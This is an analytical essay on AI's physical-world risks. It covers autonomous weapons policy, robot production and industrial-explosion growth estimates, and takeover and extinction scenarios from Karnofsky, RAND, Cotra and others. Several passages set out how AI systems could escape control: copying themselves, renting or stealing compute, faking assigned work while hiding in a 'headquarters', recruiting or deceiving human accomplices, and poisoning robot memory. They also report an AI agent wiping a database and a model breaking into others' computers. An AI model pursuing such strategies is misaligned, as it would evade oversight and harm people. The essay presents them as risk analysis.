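The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining what level is appropriate. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before deployment, though some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

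The directive is about weapons, so its reviews do not cover a program like Maven, which recommends targets but leaves people to launch the weapons. The laws of war still apply. They require attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, but they set no minimum time for doing so.

International talks have also focused on weapons that act alone. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiating binding rules. More than 100 countries wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

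The talks ran through the night and ended on 21 November with a much weaker result. The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. The Guardian blames Russian objections for the failure, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark complained that countries had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

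Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, without the objectors. Campaigners against landmines did that in 1997, after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. Most of the world's countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

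## How many machines there could be, and how fast they could multiply

However capable an AI system becomes, its physical effects depend on how many robots, vehicles and drones exist and how quickly factories can make more. At the present pace, the world's stock of industrial robots takes about eight years to double. Some researchers calculate that doubling would take about a year once AI and robots could do all the work of making robots.

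### Robots and drones in 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. Roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady growth. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, so a general AI system would need new connections and software to make much use of them.

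Professional service robots carry goods, clean floors and guide visitors. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that their sales rose 24 per cent to almost 250,000 units in 2025.

Humanoids are far rarer. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that many did no productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting training data. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three conflicting counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) implies a fourth count of about 24,000 worldwide.

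Definitions explain some of the disagreement. The research firm Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026, a rise of 210 per cent, according to Yicai's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). That implies about 16,000 in 2025, more than twice the federation's figure. The federation counts only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres that buyers want for commercial work, which leaves out many small models. Most humanoids still do little industrial work. Entertainment, education and data collection accounted for more than 60 per cent of the shipments Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026, compared with 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for logistics, according to Yang's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (2026).

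Drones are the one kind of flying or walking machine that a country already makes by the million. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine produces 10 million a year and aims to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most are small. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts this year's output of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, at 8 to 9 million. Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

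An army uses up attack drones almost as fast as it receives them, so yearly production greatly overstates how many an AI system could command at once. Zelensky's first pledge, of 1 million drones a year, met with scepticism, but output of a cheap, simple machine can evidently grow very fast with ordinary human workers, at least when other countries supply many of the parts.

### Forethought's three stages

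An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth in physical output once machines can build and run more machines without human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) divides this growth into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs it. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system follow the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the average worker's output. Better-run firms could triple output, and office workers who move into manual jobs after AI replaces them could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to ten.

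The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high. It comes from comparing top firms with the average, and some firms do better because of advantages that AI advice can't give other firms, such as location or pricing power. The researcher Damon Binder cites evidence that the best tenth of plants in a typical industry get at least 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and that only about a third of such differences reflect things AI could fix. On those figures, better management adds about 17 per cent, and the total gain falls from tenfold to a little under fivefold. Doubling the number of manual workers would also not double output unless they had twice as many tools and machines.

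The second stage starts when robots replace the manual workers. Many factories would make parts for one another's machines, and together they could reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half of its physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one if factories ran day and night under better management. The second uses a $100,000 humanoid robot, which would pay for itself in five months by doing work worth $240,000 a year. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new robots also need new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would make design and planning cheaper. But their appendix concludes that the initial doubling time is "a few years", so one year is best read as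 an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The number of robots would then double faster as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things from very small parts. It might bring doubling times down to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a rat grows from food that other organisms have already made, while a robot needs refined metals and computer chips.

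### What Binder calculated

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, shows how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest detailed tables describe 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

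The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. If steelworks grew faster than power stations, they would soon run short of electricity, so at the fastest lasting rate all industries grow together. Every good must then satisfy the same balance:

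*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in producing it, *Dx* is what replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. Nothing is left over for consumers. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the highest *g*. Binder replaces human workers with robots and computers, which the economy also has to produce, and otherwise keeps 2017 production methods.

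Suppose an economy has a single industry in which each unit of capital yields 0.7 units of new capital a year, after repairs, and new capital goes to work immediately. After *t* years, the capital stock is e^(0.7*t*) times its initial size. It has doubled when 0.7*t* equals ln 2, which is about 0.693, so doubling takes 0.693 ÷ 0.7, or 0.99 years.

Binder's results for the real tables are close to that. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind his essay, the growth rate is 0.56 a year (a doubling time of 1.2 years) if plants keep their present hours, and 0.79 (about 11 months) if they run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency.

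This is much faster than today's economy, which takes decades to double, because more of the output goes into making more machinery. The machinery itself is the same. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories today would be pointless, because nobody would be free to work in them. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction rises from about 5 to 20 per cent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent.

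The present economy would need time to change what it produces. Binder models this in *The AI Industrial Explosion* and finds that energy production, the slowest essential industry to expand, would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. Industry forecasters expect far fewer. Bank of America, quoted by Reuters, predicts 1.2 million humanoids by 2030.

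Binder also thinks the doubling time may be shorter than his one-year figure. He estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that output could double in four to eight months with older production methods, cheaper short-lived equipment, and no offices or canteens. Older methods would suit an economy in which labour costs almost nothing. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder is confident in the adjustment for offices and canteens, but much less confident in the other two.

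### Robot costs and ten doublings

Binder claims in an essay that a humanoid robot could pay for itself in six weeks, and the arithmetic is right. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker and works around the clock does $720 of work a day, which covers its price in just under 42 days.

The price is plausible for mass production. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to get its full-size Optimus down to $20,000, though Binder says current humanoids generally cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the payback calculation leaves out the computer that runs the robot's AI. On Binder's central figures, that adds about $14,000 per robot and lengthens the payback to two months.

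The robot's speed matters more. Rivière and Denain found in February that robots typically work at between a tenth and a third of human speed. At a third, a $30,000 robot working 20 hours a day does $200 of work a day and pays for itself in five months. At a tenth, it takes 500 days. The six-week payback time is therefore for a robot that nobody can yet buy. Such a short payback time also could not last, because the wage that makes the robot so profitable would fall as robots became common.

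A short payback is not the same as a short doubling time, since more robots also require more mines, power stations and factories. For the same reason, dearer robots do less damage to Binder's result than one might expect. If robots and their computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with plants running around the clock rises from about 11 months to 18. (His essay says such an increase would not affect growth "significantly", which is generous for a growth rate that falls by two-fifths.)

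Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in the number of machines. Ten doublings multiply that number by 1,024 (2¹⁰), which turns a million machines into slightly more than a billion.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | From a million machines to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Present growth in industrial robots | 80 years |
| 2 years | Close to Binder's estimate with delays, dearer resources and a good deal of consumption | 20 years |
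| 1 year | Binder's and Forethought's main estimates | 10 years |
| 6 months | Binder's estimate with different production methods | 5 years |

The last doubling is much harder than the first because it requires 512 million new machines in the time the first took to add one million. A shortage that nobody notices at the start can therefore stop growth before the end.

### Construction, materials and energy

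Binder assumes in all his growth rates that AI can already do every job in the economy. Apart from that assumption, his replies about physical obstacles rest on industrial data and are the strongest part of his case.

Factories take time to build, and in a fast-growing economy this delay slows growth substantially. In the single-industry example, if new capital starts work after *T* years, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = 0.7e^(−*gT*). A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.3 years, and a two-year delay to 2.0 years.

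Binder's full calculation gives a similar answer. With plants running around the clock, output would double in about a year and a half, even if buildings took two years on average to become useful and equipment took six months. An average wait of two years corresponds to about four years of construction, because builders commit the materials gradually, whereas Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. This reply depends on robots being able to do building work, though not faster than people do.

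Metals are a smaller problem. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Binder expects that as the best deposits run out, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and that all the metals together would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77.

Oil is different, since building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder proposes switching to electricity. With nuclear power or with solar panels and batteries, at projected 2030 costs, the doubling time would be about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. But the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this was far too little, and Binder agreed, acknowledging that batteries can be expensive. Nuclear plants commonly take much longer to build than car factories. Energy could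 well push the doubling time past two years, but it seems unlikely to push it to ten.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that computer chips could be another obstacle. Chipmaking is very complicated and its equipment takes a long time to deliver, so extra spending might not expand production quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy would need, but he had not looked into it in detail and accepted that his tables could hide a chip shortage inside a larger industry. The whole method has this weakness, because a table of 402 industries gives averages, and an economy can run short of one particular machine even when the average for its industry looks fine.

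### Tasks, rules and the assumption behind the estimate

The economists Jones and Tonetti think automation will cause growth to accelerate very slowly because of "weak links", meaning that doing more of one task rarely makes up for a shortage of another. A factory with perfect robots but too few safety inspectors still has to wait for the inspectors. So even when machines do most tasks, the tasks left to people limit output.

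Binder replies that people freed from the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The arithmetic holds if anyone can learn the remaining work, but 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. If one task in five could not be automated, the limit would be fivefold, or just over two doublings. Binder expects that by then someone would have found a way to automate the rest. Here he relies on his assumption a second time, because he treats AI's success at other tasks as a reason to expect success at the tasks where it has failed.

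The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical goods, so a shortage of babysitters or singers does not affect his result, but it would matter a lot to an estimate of the whole economy.

Regulation could also slow or forbid growth. Binder accepts that rules would delay the robots but doubts that rules could stop them, because a country that allowed them would become vastly richer within a few years and others would feel pressure to follow. This argument also depends on his assumption that the robots can do nearly everything. A government would have much less to lose by restricting moderately useful robots. Competition between countries does not always prevent restrictions, either. China suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide after the stoppage in Wuhan, despite its rivalry with the United States.

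Demand for goods could also limit growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would justify three or four doublings, perhaps more if cheap production created new wants. Beyond that, growth at full speed would need another motive, most likely an arms race. If half of output went to people instead of new machines, the economy would still double every 20 months.

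Binder assumes that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, arguing that remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines under good control can do skilled work. Binder writes that current systems are "not close to AGI" and that he has failed to automate his own job. Robots' dexterity is improving quickly, but they still can't do most of what a factory needs. Binder also assumes that matching a worker takes about as much computing as the human brain does, by a common estimate. He concedes that needing a thousand times more could slow growth considerably, though he doubts this would last.

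Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder comes close to agreeing. He writes that the slow-growth forecasts of the economists he disagrees with amount to a prediction that full automation will not happen, which "may be right". He thinks slow adoption of AI would only postpone the explosion, but this also assumes that full automation eventually arrives. If it does, one to three years is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time for physical output after the first few years. Input-output tables cannot show when that growth would begin, and an economy in which robots do half the work could grow much more slowly than one in which they do all of it.

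## How much an AI system could do without machines of its own

An AI system can have physical effects without controlling any robots, which may stay scarce for years. It can get people to do the physical work and run on computers that other people own and maintain. Direct control of machines adds only what the system can't get in those two ways.

### Influence without a body

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a body is only one channel of influence, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They are replying to a common objection to warnings about AI, that it has no body. But intelligence alone doesn't give an AI system access to any of these channels, so anyone who claims that such a system could do great harm has to explain which one it would use.

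One way an AI system without machines of its own might act is by persuading people to help it, whether through deception, blackmail or a sincere offer. Someone who acts on a plausible email may never learn that an AI system wrote it. But people can refuse or report the request. Suppose a plan needs 20 accomplices, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 50 accomplices, it falls to about 8 per cent. An AI system that used connected machines instead would avoid the risk of being reported by accomplices, although the machines' owners might notice unusual activity.

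An AI system could pay people to act for it instead of persuading them, because a contractor doesn't have to share the client's aims. It could earn the money by trading or doing remote work, sign contracts digitally, and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

A system could also copy itself. A model is a set of files, so anyone or anything that obtains the files can run another copy on suitable hardware. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. If a rogue system spread further, it adds, stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. However, the largest models need racks of specialised chips, which limits where a copy could run undetected.

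If a system can't rent those chips, it could try to steal access to them. The Zero Energy test and the break-in at Hugging Face make this look easier than it did a few years ago.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour RAND exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials during a massive cyberattack. A week into the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so a mistake about who was responsible could itself do harm. The exercises assumed that the agents would spread,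 so they are evidence about preparedness but not about how likely such an attack is.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The clearest argument that AI systems could overpower people without starting with any machines is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), from the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving, where Binder works. He assumed that many AI systems with human-like abilities were cooperating to overthrow humanity and considered whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would attack.

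Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could win by outnumbering them, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a single system far cleverer than any person. There could be so many systems because training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running it would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run the system for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each, over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

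Those inputs were rough guesses about a system that might exist around 2036, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If running a copy took a hundred times as much computing, there would still be about three million copies. Treating copies as independent workers is a bigger problem. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that copies share weaknesses and may coordinate badly, and that each needs energy, hardware and permissions to do useful work.

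People could also switch the servers off. Karnofsky answered that the AI systems would first acquire a "headquarters", property where they could run servers safely. A human ally might rent the building in their own name, giving the authorities little reason to look inside. Or the systems might stay on a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to be doing. From either base, they could earn money, recruit more allies and break into other computers. He compared them to rebels who mostly avoid attacking until they see a chance of winning.

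Karnofsky thought that keeping AI systems rare would not remove the danger, because a single system that hacked into enough servers could start the same process. He quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Karnofsky's argument is weakest where it assumes that AI systems would side with each other against people. If many companies and governments have their own AI systems, those systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replied that this would not help if the systems cooperated against people, which is true, but systems with different goals might have as much reason to expose a plot as to join it.

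In his scenario, the AI systems eventually win by building robots and military equipment, taking control of other people's equipment, or developing weapons such as bioweapons. Starting without a body may therefore be only a temporary handicap, but the scenario gives little reason to think a system could do without machines from start to finish.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on robots, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Like Karnofsky, they considered whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try. But they counted only the death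 of every human, so a disaster that left a few thousand survivors, enough to revive the species, did not qualify.

They examined three threats. The verdicts in the table come from the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* and from Vermeer's article.

| Threat | What an AI system would have to do | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Mislead the people who control the weapons, or gain control of the weapons itself | No plausible way to cause extinction |
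| Pathogens | Create and spread disease, then reach the communities that had isolated themselves | Cannot be ruled out, but the likelihood is unknown |
| Malicious geoengineering (deliberately overheating the climate) | Organise the secret mass production of powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, RAND's team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold afterwards, because people are so numerous and spread out. Killing everyone with a disease would be difficult for similar reasons. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's population would still leave more than 800,000 people, many of them presumably in places that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would also leave some habitable places, so the third scenario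 requires greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide.

The team concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- integration with key *cyber-physical systems*, meaning physical equipment under computer control, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
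- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan in time.

Two of RAND's four requirements concern machines. A system might achieve a lot through persuasion, but according to RAND it would still need access to dangerous equipment and the ability to keep running while society collapsed. The final stage, killing the last isolated survivors, would be the hardest because it would take further action when few people were left to carry it out.

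The study's findings are less reassuring than its starting hypothesis. RAND's team called geoengineering a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis and could not dismiss pathogens. It also noted that combining methods might make each one less demanding for an attacker. Vermeer said it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. He opposed halting AI development over such an uncertain risk, and favoured AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the worst greenhouse gases and better pandemic monitoring.

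### The reply to RAND

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, published *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected, among other things, that RAND had given no reason why a future AI system would limit itself to three methods. This is a fair warning against treating the study as proof of safety. But the Observatory did not describe a fourth method, as one reader complained, and nobody can estimate the danger of an unspecified method.

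The Observatory's main argument was that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. An AI system could likewise take control by showing enough strength, then cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

The first part of this argument is right and exposes a gap in RAND's study, which did not cover a permanent loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki treat such a loss as a catastrophe in itself, even if people survive and prosper. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, considers a gradual loss of control the most likely kind, with AI models gaining influence over social and economic life and over decisions. That could happen without any of RAND's scenarios occurring.

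But Rotterdam is a poor example of power without machines, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had bombers overhead and troops and tanks already in the country. The attack persuaded them because Germany could obviously repeat it. An AI system with only an internet connection would need a comparable threat, perhaps against a power grid, and people would have to believe it could carry the threat out.

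The Observatory also objected that RAND's pathogen scenario required capable robots when an AI system could hire or trick people instead. According to The Sociable's summary, RAND had allowed for human help as an alternative. The objection is sound for the early stages of a plot, when there are plenty of people to hire, but not for the last stage.

Its stronger point is that a system would not need all four of RAND's abilities at the start. A system that gained control while it still depended on people could make them build the robots that would later replace them. The lack of robots today is therefore better evidence against a quick extinction than against a slow one.

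### Who would keep the power on?

A system that depends on people to repair and power its machines can do great damage, but it cannot keep running without those people. In RAND's pathogen scenario, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. A system that foresaw this and needed to keep running would have a reason to keep people alive. This dependence would not restrain a system that misjudged it, a system whose goal did not require it to survive, or a person who used AI to cause a massacre.

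The system's dependence on people also gives them some power over it, since they could refuse to maintain it. To use that power, they would have to know what they were maintaining, and an electrician who repairs a data centre's power supply usually doesn't know what its servers are computing.

This dependence would end if a population of AI systems became what Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls self-sufficient, meaning that it could survive and keep growing after every human had died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research organisation METR, thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Her essay, from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, lists some of the work robots would have to do, such as maintaining power stations and buildings, mining quartz, turning it into silicon and making new chips. She stresses that AI systems might take control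 of the world before they are self-sufficient, and might become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack.

Automating nearly all of the work would not be enough. Suppose that 10 million robots each break down once a week and that robots can do 99 per cent of the repairs. The other 1 per cent, or 100,000 repairs in the first week, need a person. If all the people had died and no new robots arrived, about 59 per cent of the robots (0.99⁵²) would still work after a year, and about 7 per cent after five years. New robots could make up the loss, but only if the factories, mines and power stations needed to make them also ran without people.

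The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficiency is much further away. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with 50 years as his middle estimate. He doubted that robots would soon match human hands or last long enough between repairs. He also argued that much of the knowledge in chip factories exists only in the heads of their staff. If all those people vanished, he suggested, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

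Cotra replied that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thought the first self-sufficient systems might rely on small, partly biological machines instead of humanoid robots, though this idea is far more speculative.

Progress in robot models in late 2026 weakens Lee's doubts about dexterity. It weakens his point about repairs much less, because a model's success at a task does not show how long the robot's motors will last. His longer timeline also fits better with the current number of robots. But if robot production began doubling every year or so, the number of robots would soon stop being the main obstacle.

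Cotra and Lee also disagreed about how many people a nearly self-sufficient system would need. Cotra thought a few thousand people, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI system through earpieces, might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because the odd jobs that robots can't do are scattered across the world, from mines in Chile to the crawl spaces where technicians connect cables. An AI system might be able to pay or coerce a few thousand people in one place, but tens of millions in many countries would be much harder to control. If those workers stopped, the system's machines would gradually fail.

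## How an AI system with such access could cause harm

An AI system can do a lot of harm even while it still needs people to repair its machines, and most of the ways this could happen involve no plan against anyone. The system might make a mistake, a user might tell it to do harm, an outsider might take it over, or it might pursue a goal of its own.

Four different causes can lead to damage that looks the same. Suppose an AI system that runs the heating in a block of flats shuts down the boiler on a freezing night, and the pipes burst. The system may have relied on a broken thermometer. The landlord may have ordered the shutdown to drive out a tenant, or an intruder may have sent the command. Or the system may have been told to save gas while keeping the flats warm, and found that hours it logged as maintenance did not count towards the warmth target. A second thermometer would have helped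 only if the cause was the broken thermometer.

### Kinds of harm

*Embodied AI* is AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a body, such as a robot or a car. Perlo and colleagues sort its risks by kind of harm rather than by cause.

| Kind of harm | Examples | What a body adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A robot puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table; robots stuck in a jam run somebody over while freeing themselves | The system can injure people directly |
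| Informational | A home robot records the people around it, or gives them false information | Its sensors move from room to room, unlike a fixed camera |
| Economic | Robots replace manual workers, and the robots' owners gain wealth and power | Automation extends to physical work |
| Social | A robot surgeon removes a healthy organ, and nobody knows who is liable | A biased or unexplained decision can injure someone |

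The economic harms could happen even if every robot did exactly what its owner wanted, so more reliable robots would not prevent them.

Perlo and colleagues divide physical harm into purposeful and accidental. They count misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, as accidental. This puts misalignment in the same category as ordinary mistakes, but a system that has made a mistake will usually change course when somebody points it out, while a misaligned system might work around the correction.

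Physical harm is often impossible to undo. Jason Lemkin could restore the database that Replit's agent wiped, but a flooded flat or a broken leg cannot be restored in the same way. Some digital harm is also irreversible, because nobody can recall stolen data once it has spread, and staff can reverse some physical actions, for example by reopening a valve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

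People also have less time to intervene than they do with a chatbot's advice. A system that acts alone and sends a command every five seconds will send 720 commands between an operator's hourly checks of the log. Physical harm is at least easy to notice. Residents who lose their water supply will complain within hours, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into other organisations' computers.

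### Mistakes

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, divides embodied systems into five layers: perception, reasoning, planning, physical action, and an "agentic" layer that adds memory and the use of software tools. A lock that recognises faces has only perception. A museum guide robot that talks to visitors also reasons, and a self-driving car also plans. Robot arms and humanoids handle objects as well, and future robots may have all five layers.

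Each layer adds new ways to fail, and faults can spread from one layer to the next. A misread road sign can lead to a wrong belief about the road, then a bad route, then a collision. If each of five layers works correctly 99 per cent of the time and none catches another's mistakes, about 49 in every 1,000 actions will fail, compared with 10 for a single layer.

Real systems can do better than this, because a planner may reject a picture of the road that makes no sense. The survey also mostly covers attacks that researchers have studied, so it is more useful for identifying where systems can fail than for estimating how often they do. Waymo's cars perceive, reason and plan, yet they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

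Some mistakes concern how a robot treats people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) examined the choices two language models, GPT-3.5 and the small Mistral 7B, would make for a robot. The researchers wrote 16 tasks, such as a security patrol that rates people as low, medium or high risk, and inserted descriptions of people by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age into each one. They recorded the probability the model gave to each permitted answer. A robot built this way acts on the most probable answer.

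In a security patrol task, Mistral 7B gave "high risk" a probability of at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people, compared with an average of about 0.4. GPT-3.5 rarely gave harmful answers, but it assigned them high probabilities when it did. When predicting the state of an office, it gave "dirty" a probability of at least 0.8 if the occupant was a teenager or had ADHD, and close to zero for most other people. It also predicted a dirty office for a "gypsy" but not for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same group.

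In a rescue task, both models tended to give low priority to white and able-bodied people. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive, because other groups are often more vulnerable in disasters. But a rescue robot should presumably base its priorities on who is trapped and hurt.

No robot moved in these tests, and the researchers deliberately gave the models personal details that a careful designer would leave out. Both models are also years out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. It is still worrying that a bias would be the same in every robot that ran the same model, as the driving faults were in Waymo's fleet, whereas a prejudiced human guard works at only one entrance.

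### Users who want to do harm

Azeem and colleagues also tested whether language models would approve harmful instructions for a robot. Every model approved some instructions that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. Perlo and colleagues report that other researchers have gotten commercially available robots that run on language models to follow harmful instructions.

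Harmful purposes can be hard to recognise in a physical task. Wheeling away an empty wheelchair could be theft, or it could be a favour to an owner who has asked for a repair, and the command may be identical in both cases. Refusing too readily would make a model useless as a helper, but following every command would sometimes mean helping a thief.

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot still needs the skill, strength and nerve to act on it. If that person controlled a capable robot, they might need much less of all three and could act from another country. Azeem and colleagues warn that abusers could use robots to watch or injure a partner. A user with a fleet of robots could act in many places at once without recruiting accomplices.

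People can already misuse cars and drones without AI, so general AI systems would most increase harms that used to require expertise or the cooperation of several people. This is why Davidson and colleagues worry about armies that need fewer soldiers.

### Takeover by an outsider

An outsider who takes over an AI system can control everything the system has permission to command. The hackers who tripped Ukraine's circuit breakers in 2022 needed months of preparation. If a utility had already connected an AI system to its breakers and taught it what each one does, an intruder who controlled that system could skip much of that preparation. The commands would also come from an authorised account, so they might look normal in the logs.

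The variety of industrial equipment normally limits how far one intruder can get, but it would offer less protection against an intruder who controlled a general AI system. Such a system is useful to a company partly because it can operate pumps, doors and lorries from different makers through a single interface, and the intruder could use that interface too.

Li and colleagues consider robots with memory and tools the most exposed, because an attacker can target any of the five layers. Corrupted memory can make a robot repeat unsafe behaviour long after the attack has ended, and restarting the robot would not help if it loaded the same memory again. Stolen memory can also reveal a great deal about the people around the robot.

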